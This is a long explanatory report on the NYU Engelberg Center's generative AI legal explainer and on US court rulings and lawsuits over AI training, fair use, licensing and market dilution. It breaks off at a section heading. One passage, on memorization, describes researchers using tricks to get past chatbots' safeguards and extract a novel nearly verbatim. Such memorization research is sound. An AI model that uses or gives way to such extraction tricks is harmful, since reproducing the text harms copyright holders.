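# The NYU Engelberg Center on generative AI, copyright and fair use

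## What is the Engelberg Center, and what has it published on AI and copyright?

The Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy is a research center at New York University School of Law. Its members study patents, copyright, trademarks, competition and privacy. Since 2023 several of them have also written and spoken about generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT or Stable Diffusion that produce text, images, music or code after learning patterns from very large collections of existing work. Developers often used other people's work without asking, and authors, artists, newspapers and record companies have sued them. The center's main text on the dispute is the *Generative AI Legal Explainer*, a set of questions and answers for the general public. Melodi Dincer, Jake Karr, Jason Schultz and Michael Weinberg wrote it and have revised parts of it since 19 October 2023, the date the center lists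 for it.

### The center and its people

Alfred B. Engelberg endowed the center in 1994, according to its *Year in Review* for 2022–23. He had been a patent examiner, a government patent attorney and a representative of the generic drug industry, and he helped negotiate the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which made it easier to bring generic drugs to market. Copyright has always been only one of the center's interests.

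Weinberg is the executive director. The Engelberg Center's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) names seven faculty co-directors, three of whom work on the questions this report covers. Jason Schultz runs NYU's Technology Law & Policy Clinic and was once a senior staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Jeanne Fromer did graduate research in artificial intelligence and computational linguistics at MIT before she turned to law. Christopher Sprigman worked on the government's antitrust case against Microsoft at the Department of Justice before he moved into copyright. Fromer and Sprigman wrote a free copyright casebook that more than 110 law schools now use.

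The center has several affiliated projects. Knowing Machines, which studies the data used to train AI, publishes the explainer on its own site, and Karr is a fellow there. The GLAM-E Lab works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums. With so many people and projects involved, it would be a mistake to attribute a single view of AI and copyright to the center. The opinions in the articles it lists and the panels it hosts are those of the people who wrote or spoke.

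The center was interested in copying by computers before ChatGPT existed. In December 2014 it held a panel on the appeal in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the case about Google's scanning of library books. The explainer later relied on that case. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in it, gave a keynote on fair use at a center conference in 2019.

Some of the center's people and guests are involved in the current lawsuits. Sprigman and Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, filed a brief supporting neither side in the large case against OpenAI in New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists it among 56 outside briefs that the judge, Sidney Stein, accepted on 6 November 2026. Schultz's former employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed one supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. Joe Gratz, whom the center invited to its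 lunch series for law firm partners in 2025 and 2026, is a defense lawyer in these cases. The *Master List of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, the blog with the fullest public record of the cases, names him as counsel for both OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

### Copying, fair use and the four factors

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. Somebody who reads a novel in a library makes no copy and needs no permission, but a computer must load text into memory to display a web page or analyze a novel, and the law may treat that as making a copy. A developer that feeds a million books to a model has therefore, on the face of it, infringed the copyright in every book still protected, unless it has permission or a defense.

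The defense is fair use. Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act a fair use is lawful even if the user never asked, paid or credited the owner. The section gives examples, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use;
2. the nature of the work;
3. how much of it the user took;
4. the effect on the work's market.

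A critic who quotes two paragraphs of a new novel in a review would win a fair use dispute. The purpose is criticism, which differs from the novelist's own purpose, and courts call such a use "transformative". The novel is fiction, which favors the novelist because copyright protects fiction more strongly than fact. But two paragraphs are a small part of the book, and nobody will read the review instead of buying it. If the critic posted the entire novel with a sentence of praise on top, the purpose, the amount copied and the effect on sales would all favor the novelist too. Most real disputes fall between these two examples, and there is no formula for combining the factors.

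Knowing Machines' *Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code*, the explainer's page on training, calls this test too complex to explain there. It instead summarizes the test as whether the use brings enough scientific or social benefit to outweigh the harm to copyright owners. That is a reasonable description of the spirit of fair use, but it is looser than the statute, and a reader who has only this summary gets little warning of how much may depend on the fourth factor, the effect on the market.

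The claims in all the lawsuits also fall into two kinds, training claims and output claims. A training claim concerns the copies a developer makes while building the model. The nonfiction writer Julian Sancton made one against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Knowing Machines' *Sancton v. OpenAI*, he argued that reproducing books in the training datasets was itself infringement, regardless of what the model later produced. An output claim concerns what the model produces, such as a song lyric reproduced nearly word for word.

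Training claims and output claims need different proof. A painter accused of copying can always reply that the likeness is a coincidence, so courts often ask whether the two works are "substantially similar". Mason Kortz, a lawyer at Harvard interviewed in Harvard Law Today's *Does ChatGPT violate New York Times' copyrights*, pointed out that this question is unnecessary when the developer does not dispute that the articles were in its training data. The remaining dispute in a training claim is mostly about fair use. For an output claim, the copyright owner has to identify actual outputs that are too similar to the original work.

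A plaintiff may sue over both training and outputs, and a developer could win on training and still lose on outputs. The New York Times made both claims when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Akin Gump's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023) records a third theory, somewhere between the two, that the model has "memorized" articles, so that its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) themselves contain copies.

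### How the explainer works

Dincer, Karr, Schultz and Weinberg wanted to give everyone the kind of answer that legal experts might informally give each other. They ask six questions. Three are about copyright: whether companies may train on a person's work without permission, whether a model may produce work "in the style of" a human artist, and whether users own what they generate. Two are about whether products like ChatGPT can collect personal data and whether people can have it removed from a training dataset. The last is whether a person can sue when a model makes up something false and damaging about them.

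Each question gets a short answer, a confidence score and a long answer. The short answer gives the likely result (on training, it is "Probably yes"). The score shows how much settled law supports that result, from 1, "it really is anyone's guess", to 5, "there are decades of case law to support this answer". Separating the two is useful because people without legal training easily confuse them, and a lawyer might lean firmly toward one result even where no court has yet ruled. The short answer is meant to be only the most likely one "in the most likely cases", and the long answer has to deal with the facts that could change it.

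Others have borrowed the guide's format. An NYU master's program in cybersecurity reposted its description within two weeks. A digital humanities toolkit's page, *Questions related to the GenAI output*, repeats the guide's question about owning outputs and its answer, "Probably not", then adds British and European law. The original guide is about US law. A British statute of 1988 provides for copyright in computer-generated works that have no human author, so the answer needs considerable qualification in the UK.

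### The case list and the wave of lawsuits

Alongside the questions stands a list of 24 cases, each with a page of its own. Dincer and colleagues arranged them alphabetically. Sorted by the main type of claim, they look like this:

| Main claim | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, against a developer | Andersen v. Stability AI; Authors Guild v. OpenAI; Chabon v. Meta; Chabon v. OpenAI; Concord Music Group v. Anthropic; Doe 1 v. GitHub; Getty Images v. Stability AI; Huckabee v. Meta; Kadrey v. Meta; Sancton v. OpenAI; Silverman v. OpenAI; Thomson Reuters v. ROSS; Tremblay v. OpenAI | 13 |
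| Whether AI-made work can have a copyright: registration decisions | SURYAST; Théâtre D'opéra Spatial; Zarya of the Dawn | 3 |
| Whether AI-made work can have a copyright: lawsuit | Thaler v. Perlmutter | 1 |
| Privacy and personal data | A.T. v. OpenAI; Flora v. Prisma Labs; J.L. v. Alphabet; P.M. v. OpenAI | 4 |
| Commercial use of a person's likeness | Young v. NeoCortext | 1 |
| Defamation | Battle v. Microsoft; Walters v. OpenAI | 2 |

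Some cases don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Getty added trademark claims to its copyright claims, *J.L. v. Alphabet* includes a copyright claim alongside the privacy ones, and the programmers in *Doe 1 v. GitHub* complained mainly that the company's coding tool removed their copyright notices and ignored their license terms. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* differs from the rest because ROSS built a legal search engine, not a generative model. Even so, barely half of the entries are copyright suits against developers, so it is inaccurate to cite the list as "24 AI copyright lawsuits".

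The list is a good record of how the wave of AI copyright lawsuits began. Of its 21 lawsuits, 18 date from 2023, Thomson Reuters from 2020, and Thaler and GitHub from 2022. Visual artists and Getty sued at the start of 2023, novelists and the comedian Sarah Silverman in the summer, the Authors Guild in September, and music publishers in October. By February 2024, judges had dismissed most of the claims in the first book cases against Meta and OpenAI, leaving the claim about copying for training as the main one.

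The list is a poor guide to what came afterwards. In September 2025 it still omitted both *New York Times v. Microsoft* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' suit of August 2024 that led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Some of the case pages are also out of date. Knowing Machines' page on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as accused of fraud, stops in January 2024, when a Georgia court let the case go ahead. OpenAI won outright on 19 May 2025, as its lawyers at Gibson Dunn announced. The page on training is more current than the list of cases, with a revision date of 21 November 2025.

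The number of lawsuits over generative AI has grown several times over since April 2024, when *A Legal Risk Taxonomy* (2024) reported nearly two dozen, including claims other than copyright. Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 46 copyright suits in the United States at the end of June 2025 and 65 in early December. Its *Latest U.S. Map of All Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) listed 85 in the United States and 112 worldwide on 25 February 2026, and its *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) listed 128 by 19 July. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, reported eight more in November. The total by December 2026 is therefore probably above 135.

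That is a count of filings, and the number of separate disputes still active is smaller. The blog includes suits that plaintiffs later dropped or courts merged, and a few against Anna's Archive, which is not an AI company but a shadow library (an online collection of books copied and shared without permission). A dozen of the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the Times, have been before Judge Stein as a single proceeding since April 2025. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial.

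The center itself produced a modest amount of work of various kinds over the same years. The dates in the table come mainly from the Engelberg Center's *Events* page and its list of publications.

| Date | Text or event |
|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | "Generative AI & the Creativity Cycle", a symposium that Creative Commons hosted at the center |
| 19 October 2023 | *Generative AI Legal Explainer*, by Dincer, Karr, Schultz and Weinberg |
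| October–December 2023 | Knowing Machines podcast on the data behind AI, eight episodes |
| 7 November 2023 | Workshop on legal issues in text and data mining for research |
| 21 February 2024 | "Art Beyond Copyright: AI, Appropriation, and Other Open Questions", a journal launch |
| 2025 | Sprigman's article "Copyright, Meet Antitrust", in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* |
| 23 April 2025 | Panel on antitrust tools in fair use cases, under the same title |
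| June 2025 | *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, by Weinberg for the GLAM-E Lab |
| 23 October 2025 | Lunch talk by Joe Gratz |
| 21 November 2025 | Revision of the explainer's answer on training |
| 9–10 December 2025 | Korea-US dialogue on intellectual property and the governance of algorithms |
| 14 September 2026 | Schultz on the radio program *1A*, on AI, art and the law |
| 16 September 2026 | Copyright + Technology Conference |
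| 8 October 2026 | Second lunch talk by Joe Gratz |

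## Is training on copyrighted works fair use, and have courts agreed with the explainer?

Dincer, Karr, Schultz and Weinberg answer "Probably yes". By November 2026 US courts had decided the question in three cases. Two concerned generative models, and in both a California judge held in June 2025 that the training itself was fair use. The third concerned a legal search engine, whose maker lost in 2025 and again on appeal in September 2026. The prediction has so far held for generative AI. But the judges gave great weight to where the developer got its copies and whether its product would hurt sales of the originals, which the explainer covers barely or not at all.

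### The argument for "Probably yes"

On Knowing Machines' page about training, Dincer and three colleagues start with the copyright owner's side. Training copies the work, so at first sight the copyright owner should win easily. Some datasets hold only links that the developer's software uses to fetch the works during training, but Dincer and colleagues doubt that this changes much, since everybody knows what the links are for.

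Dincer and colleagues count dozens of cases over more than 30 years in which courts had to decide whether copying by a computer without permission was lawful. They write that courts "overwhelmingly" found fair use when the copying improved computer systems, scientific knowledge, competition or access to information, and they expect courts to find the same for AI.

This is an argument from analogy, so it depends on how closely training resembles the ten older cases the page cites, which date from 1992 to 2015. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's console, so it copied Sega's game code and took it apart to learn what a cartridge needed to run. The appeals court found this fair because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional requirements, which copyright does not protect. An AI developer can similarly argue today that it copies whole books only to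 extract the patterns of language, which nobody owns.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google had scanned more than 20 million library books so that people could search them and see a few lines around each result. Judge Leval's court held that this was fair use because a search tool has a different purpose from a book and the snippets were too short to replace one. *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) was about a plagiarism checker that stored students' essays to compare them with later ones. Nobody used the stored essays for reading, and the court found that storing them was fair use too.

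The ten cases in the footnote support fair use a little less than they appear to. Atari lost *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992). The court agreed that studying a competitor's code can be fair use, but held that a copier must start from an authorized copy, and Atari had obtained Nintendo's code from the Copyright Office by falsely stating that it needed it for a lawsuit. In *Bateman v. Mnemonics* (1996), the court ordered a new trial without deciding whether the copying was fair. Both opinions support the principle that Dincer and colleagues draw from them, but *Atari* also supports the objection to using unauthorized copies, which later cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

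### Did earlier courts "overwhelmingly" favor fair use?

For a 2008 study, Barton Beebe, a law professor at NYU, read 306 fair use opinions from 215 cases, covering 1978 to 2005. Fewer than half of them found fair use. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dincer and colleagues' "overwhelmingly", because their claim is only about copying by computers for a socially beneficial purpose, while Beebe counted every kind of dispute, including biographies, parodies and photocopied articles.

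This restriction partly produces the result. A judge who rejects fair use will seldom describe the copying as socially beneficial, so the cases that developers lost tend to be left out of the count. A better check is to look for defendants who copied in bulk by computer and lost, and there are some well-known ones. In 2000 a New York court ruled against MP3.com, which had copied tens of thousands of CDs so that their owners could listen online. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the appeals court in New York ruled against a company that recorded television around the clock, made it searchable and let clients watch clips of up to ten minutes. Neither case is among the ten, so "usually" would be easier to defend than "overwhelmingly".

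Rights holders also argue that the older cases have lost some of their force. In its brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) tries to distinguish the Google Books, image search and reverse engineering decisions, and argues that *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) undermines the fair use rulings on which OpenAI relies. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court held that a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, licensed to a magazine, served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on, and that a new meaning or style did not make up for this. The objection has some weight because all ten of the explainer's cases predate *Warhol*, but both California judges ruled after *Warhol* and still found training highly transformative.

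### Is a model learning or copying?

Dincer and colleagues expect the result to depend largely on two questions, one of which is whether courts will distinguish "copying" from "learning". A novelist can read a hundred library books for inspiration without infringing copyright, even if she remembers them well. If judges see training the same way, they are more likely to find it fair use.

Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, objects to the comparison in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*. He argues that the novelist doesn't need fair use because human memory is not a "copy" in the legal sense, while a developer does make copies and needs a defense for them whatever happens afterwards. The Copyright Office made a related point in its May 2025 report, which said that a student cannot rely on fair use to copy every book in a library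 for their education.

The two California judges disagreed about comparing AI training to human learning. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup said the authors might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Both judges still found the training to be fair use, so the comparison was probably less decisive than Dincer and colleagues expected. It remains popular with defendants. Hendrix reports that OpenAI and Microsoft are now telling the court in New York that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them.

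### Does the model contain the books?

The other question is whether the trained model contains copies of the works. Dincer and colleagues write that lawyers do not clearly understand how a model represents individual works. The copyright owner's case is stronger if the model contains a work in some identifiable form than if training has reduced it to general patterns.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how likely models with public parameters were to continue a passage from a book word for word. The models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial chatbots. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for the continuation, using tricks to get past the safeguards where necessary. They recovered about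 96% of the same novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

So the answer varies by book and by model. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' own expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. A model is more likely to reproduce a famous novel that many websites quote than an obscure one that appeared once in its training data, so a ruling about one plaintiff's books may not apply to another's.

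Memorization also does not necessarily defeat fair use for training. Alsup was willing to assume that Claude had memorized books, but he still ruled for Anthropic on training because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS: a search engine that competed with its source

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. The opinions are in the public domain, but Thomson Reuters, which runs the rival service Westlaw, employs editors to write "headnotes", short summaries of each legal point in an opinion. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", and the program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

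Judge Stephanos Bibas planned in 2023 to leave fair use mostly to a jury, but on 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against ROSS. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, this was the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas set aside precedents like *Sega* because they concerned functional code and copying that innovators could not avoid. He also found harm to a possible market for AI training data. Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that it did not matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had ever used that market.

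Matthew Sag, a law professor who writes about copyright and machine learning, wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that the court gave little explanation of why *iParadigms* and Google Books did not protect ROSS too. The closest it came, he wrote, was that ROSS retrieved judicial opinions for users much as Westlaw did.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling for 2,243 headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her opinion for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) relied on two facts, that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and that it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

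*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) details the court's reasoning in the ROSS case. ROSS's users never saw a headnote, but the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find law. Unlike Google's search tool, which could send readers to buy a book, ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. ROSS also did not need to copy the headnotes, as Accolade had needed to copy Sega's code, because it could have written its questions from some ten million free opinions. ROSS had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help its defense because each headnote counted as a complete work.

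*ROSS* is a setback for the explainer's argument because it involved the kind of use that Dincer and colleagues say courts reward. A new company copied by computer, showed the copied text to nobody, increased competition and wanted to widen access to the law. The decision also gives rights holders a useful precedent, and Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance soon published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues instead that the court did fair use a disservice. It also faults the court on "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea.

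The court's own summary of its holding is much narrower than the account in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), which reports a general rule against training wherever owners could sell licenses. ROSS's program also generated no new text. The court's reasoning should matter most where a model does the same job as the work it was trained on, such as a chatbot that summarizes the day's news after training on newspapers. It would be harder to apply to a model that helps programmers after training on novels.

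### Bartz v. Anthropic: bought books and pirated books

*Bartz* is the best illustration of why the source of the copies matters. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned every page, as IP Update describes. Three writers sued. On 23 June 2025 Alsup analyzed each use of the books separately:

| What Anthropic did | Was it fair use? |
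|---|---|
| Copied books to train Claude | Yes |
| Scanned print books it had bought and kept the files | Yes |
| Downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library | No |

Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could buy a used novel and scan it, because the file merely replaced the paper copy in a more convenient form. It could then train on the file, because Alsup considered training highly transformative. But it could not download the same novel from a shadow library, even though the model would learn the same things from that copy. A later plan to train on the book did not excuse the download, and Alsup called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", in a passage quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense*.

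Alsup then allowed authors to sue as a group, which greatly increased the possible damages. For willful infringement, a US court can award between $750 and $150,000 per work. Damages for the roughly 480,000 books covered by the eventual settlement could therefore have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, ranks this among the largest settlements in US copyright litigation. Mills dates its approval to July 2026.

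The payment was for the pirated library, though people sometimes cite it as the price of training on books without a license. Alsup's ruling that training was fair use still stands, but because the parties settled, no appeals court will review it in this case.

The version of the explainer's answer dated 21 November 2025 cites no ruling from that year and does not discuss how a developer obtained its copies, although *Bartz* was by then five months old. That is the most serious omission on the page for a writer who wants to know whether a company may use her book. "Probably yes" is a fair summary of the law on training, but a company that took the book from a shadow library may still owe her money.

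### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Meta also used shadow libraries to train its Llama models, and 13 authors sued. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. He disagreed with Alsup about piracy, treating the unlawful source as relevant but not decisive in judging whether the training was fair. The authors also claimed that Meta had distributed their books to other users while downloading them. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* notes that this claim survived because neither side had asked him to rule on it.

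Chhabria thought the effect on the market was the most important factor. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. He rejected the first claim on the evidence of the 50 words and the second as circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law already required the copier to pay one.

Chhabria was much more interested in market dilution, an argument the plaintiffs had barely made. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones in the time a person needs to write a chapter, without copying a line. Readers have limited time and money, so if they buy the generated novels, human novelists sell fewer. Chhabria expected this to harm unknown writers more than famous ones, and he thought it would often make unlicensed training unlawful. But the plaintiffs had offered no useful evidence of it, so Meta won. He stressed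 that he had ruled only that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's conduct was lawful in general.

Alsup had rejected the same idea two days before. In his view, copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. *Sega* supports him, because the court there considered it a benefit that Accolade's copying led to more games that competed with Sega's. It is also hard to say that copying one particular novel did the damage, because Llama would write romances just as well if Meta had left that novel out.

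Defenders of dilution have a decent reply to the problem of cause. The Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so they should consider the effect of copying everyone's novels. The statute also refers to the effect "upon the potential market", without limiting it to sales lost to a copy. Precedent still leans toward Alsup's view, because earlier courts nearly always looked for a substitute that used the plaintiff's own expression. *ROSS* doesn't settle the matter, because Westlaw faced one direct competitor rather than a flood of new works.

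Much of the press reported the June 2025 decisions as a general victory for developers. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu et al., 2025) warns against this reading because each judge ruled narrowly on the facts of his case. With better evidence on sales, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* might have won.

### The Copyright Office and the case against fair use

A month before those rulings, the Copyright Office released a report on training. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the report concluded that some uses will be fair and others will not. Noncommercial research that does not reproduce works in its outputs is the easiest use to defend, and the hardest is a commercial product that draws on huge numbers of works to compete with them, especially if the developer obtained them illegally. The Office also accepted market dilution, but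 acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". Courts may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Office, goes further in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, whose argument would make the ten precedents irrelevant. She argues that a language model needs the expression itself, whereas developers often say that they copy works only to extract unprotected information, as Accolade did. A model would learn little about writing prose from the facts in a telephone directory, and developers want good books because of how they are written. Google copied books to help people find them, but chatbot developers copy them to produce more writing.

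Charlesworth's argument is a strong answer to the comparison with *Sega*, and stronger than the complaint that training is "just copying". But a use can depend on expression and still be transformative. Both California judges accepted that training draws on how authors write, and still found its purpose different enough to be transformative. Her argument is most convincing when she combines it with harm to the market, the issue on which judges disagree most.

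### The next rulings

The next decision may come in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

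Lee has sent mixed signals on fair use. In October she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. In November a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs, but they may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

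The New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft is larger, with publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). OpenAI quotes the US government's brief in its favor, and several of the outside briefs argue against the market dilution theory. The parties finished their written arguments in November, and Judge Stein will now schedule a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). He has to follow the appeals court that decided both Google Books and *TVEyes*, so each side has a binding precedent to cite. A decision on the music generator Suno will take longer, because by March 2026 the court had already moved the summary judgment stage to 8 January 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back*, 2026).

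## What have the center's authors and speakers said about markets, permission and the cost of collecting data?

A developer that doesn't want to rely on future court rulings could train only on works that are free to use or that it has paid for. Weinberg has argued that it is hard even to know which works are free, and a lawyer who negotiated for OpenAI told an audience at the center that there are too many owners to make a deal with each. Sprigman has proposed that judges borrow methods from antitrust law to decide whether a copy competes with the original. The programs that collect training data also keep knocking museum and library websites offline, a problem that Weinberg has studied and that copyright law barely addresses.

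### Checking the rights in one photograph

Weinberg first published *Clearing Rights For A 'Non-Infringing' Collection Of AI Training Media Is Hard* on his own blog in March 2024. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, republished it on 31 May, the date the center lists. Weinberg (2024) believes most training is fair use in the US and so needs no permission. But the lawsuits had led some groups to build "non-infringing" collections, and he thought these would show how hard it is to get permission right at scale.

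He looked at Source.Plus, a tool from a company called Spawning. It offered more than 37 million images that were supposedly either in the public domain or under CC0, a Creative Commons declaration by which owners give up their copyright. Many of the images were clearly old enough to be free. He then clicked on the first photograph he found on the home page, a picture of a crowded library reading room, and tried to confirm its status:

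1. Source.Plus gave CC0 as the license and Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, as the source.
2. The Wikimedia page led back to Pixabay, a site for free images. A user called Philipslearning had copied the file from there in March 2023, and that account no longer seemed to exist.
3. Pixabay's page showed the site's own license, which forbids selling unaltered copies and limits commercial use of images with recognizable trademarks. That is not CC0.
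4. Pixabay's terms, however, put images uploaded before 9 January 2019 under CC0, and this one dated from 17 May 2016.

So the label was probably right. Weinberg treats the upload date as matching the date stored in the file, but the file dates the photograph to 18 May 2016, one day after the upload. A time zone difference or a badly set camera clock would explain this. A person can ignore such a mismatch, but a program that checks millions of images needs a rule for handling it.

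Weinberg asks whether this is good enough for tens of millions of images, and whether a developer's honest belief in a wrong label should affect its liability. Under current US law, an honest mistake is still infringement, but a court may reduce the minimum award to $200 a work. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a collection of 37 million images would contain 370,000 still under copyright. At $200 each, the awards would total $74 million if training needs permission and every owner had registered in time to claim.

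*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) also concludes that nobody can manage copyright comprehensively at this scale. It adds that no tools exist to confirm that a developer's filtering worked.

Still, Weinberg checked one photograph, and it turned out to be fine. His article shows that checking takes a lot of work, but not how often the labels are wrong. It is also about free material, where nobody earns anything by keeping the records accurate. A publisher that sells a license can promise that it owns the rights and agree to pay if it doesn't.

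### Can developers buy licenses instead?

Matthew Stratton states his position in the title of his article, "Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees." It appeared in a Columbia Law School journal's symposium issue, *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*, alongside an article on collective licensing, in which a single organization sells rights for many owners.

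Some AI developers have made licensing deals. In May 2024 News Corp signed one with OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of some older nonfiction books $2,500 each for a three-year license, half of what the developer would pay. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 while it was still suing OpenAI. In October 2025 Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio and licensed its recordings for a new service.

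Justin Haan, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, worked on an earlier deal, between OpenAI and the Associated Press. He discussed it on a panel about paying creators at *GenAI & the Creativity Cycle* (2023), the Creative Commons symposium at the center, and said that such deals cannot cover the whole internet because negotiating with every source would cost too much. The deals since then mostly fit his view, since the sellers are companies with large catalogs. No developer could negotiate separately for every blog post and holiday photograph.

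The deals also matter in court, because a judge who sees a working market for training licenses is more likely to find that unlicensed training harms it. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* argues that the law should not count lost fees for a fair use as harm, and the judge in *Kadrey* reasoned similarly. More deals don't answer this objection, because companies sometimes pay for things they could lawfully take. Some pay Wikimedia, for example, for reliable, well-formatted access to material that anybody may copy for free.

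Haan was more interested in compulsory licenses. A musician who wants to record somebody else's published song doesn't need the songwriter's consent, but has to pay a royalty under rules set by statute. A similar license for AI would avoid millions of negotiations. Haan said the obstacle is that nobody can tell which works contributed to a given output. He also wasn't sure such a license would be good, since a painter who works in another painter's style owes nothing today.

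One way around the obstacle would be to pay for each work in the training data, whatever its effect on the outputs. But Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, said on another panel at the symposium that outsiders cannot verify what a model was trained on unless the developer documents it. The moderator, Marta Belcher, said that a company that names three sources can expect three lawsuits. A compulsory license could protect developers from such suits if they published their sources and paid, but Congress would have to create it.

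Two other speakers on the pay panel doubted that copyright was the main issue for artists. Karen Darricades of Creative Commons Canada said the issue is bargaining power. A performer who needs a deposit for a house may sell a studio all rights to their voice and digital double for $40,000, even if the studio will earn millions. Wade Wallerstein, a curator at the Gray Area arts foundation in San Francisco, heard more from artists about where their images were going than about getting paid.

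Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues, much as Darricades does, that a licensing requirement would do little for poorly paid artists, who have to sign away their rights to publishers and studios anyway. This is a good objection to the claim that licensing will rescue artists, but a weaker one to licensing itself, since the HarperCollins authors could refuse the offer and those who accepted got half of the money.

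The *2026 Copyright + Technology Conference* also addressed the practical side of licensing, in a panel on "rights administration for AI content". The speakers were Nikki Canales of the law firm Covington & Burling; Josh Freeman of ProRata.ai; Tom Kershaw of Broadcast Music, Inc., which collects royalties for songwriters; and Luciana Soares de Souza of Ircam Amplify. Another panel, on global copyright policy for AI, included officials from the US Patent and Trademark Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The center's calendar lists the conference under 16 September, but the invitation gives the date as Thursday 17 September.

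### Does the copy compete with the original?

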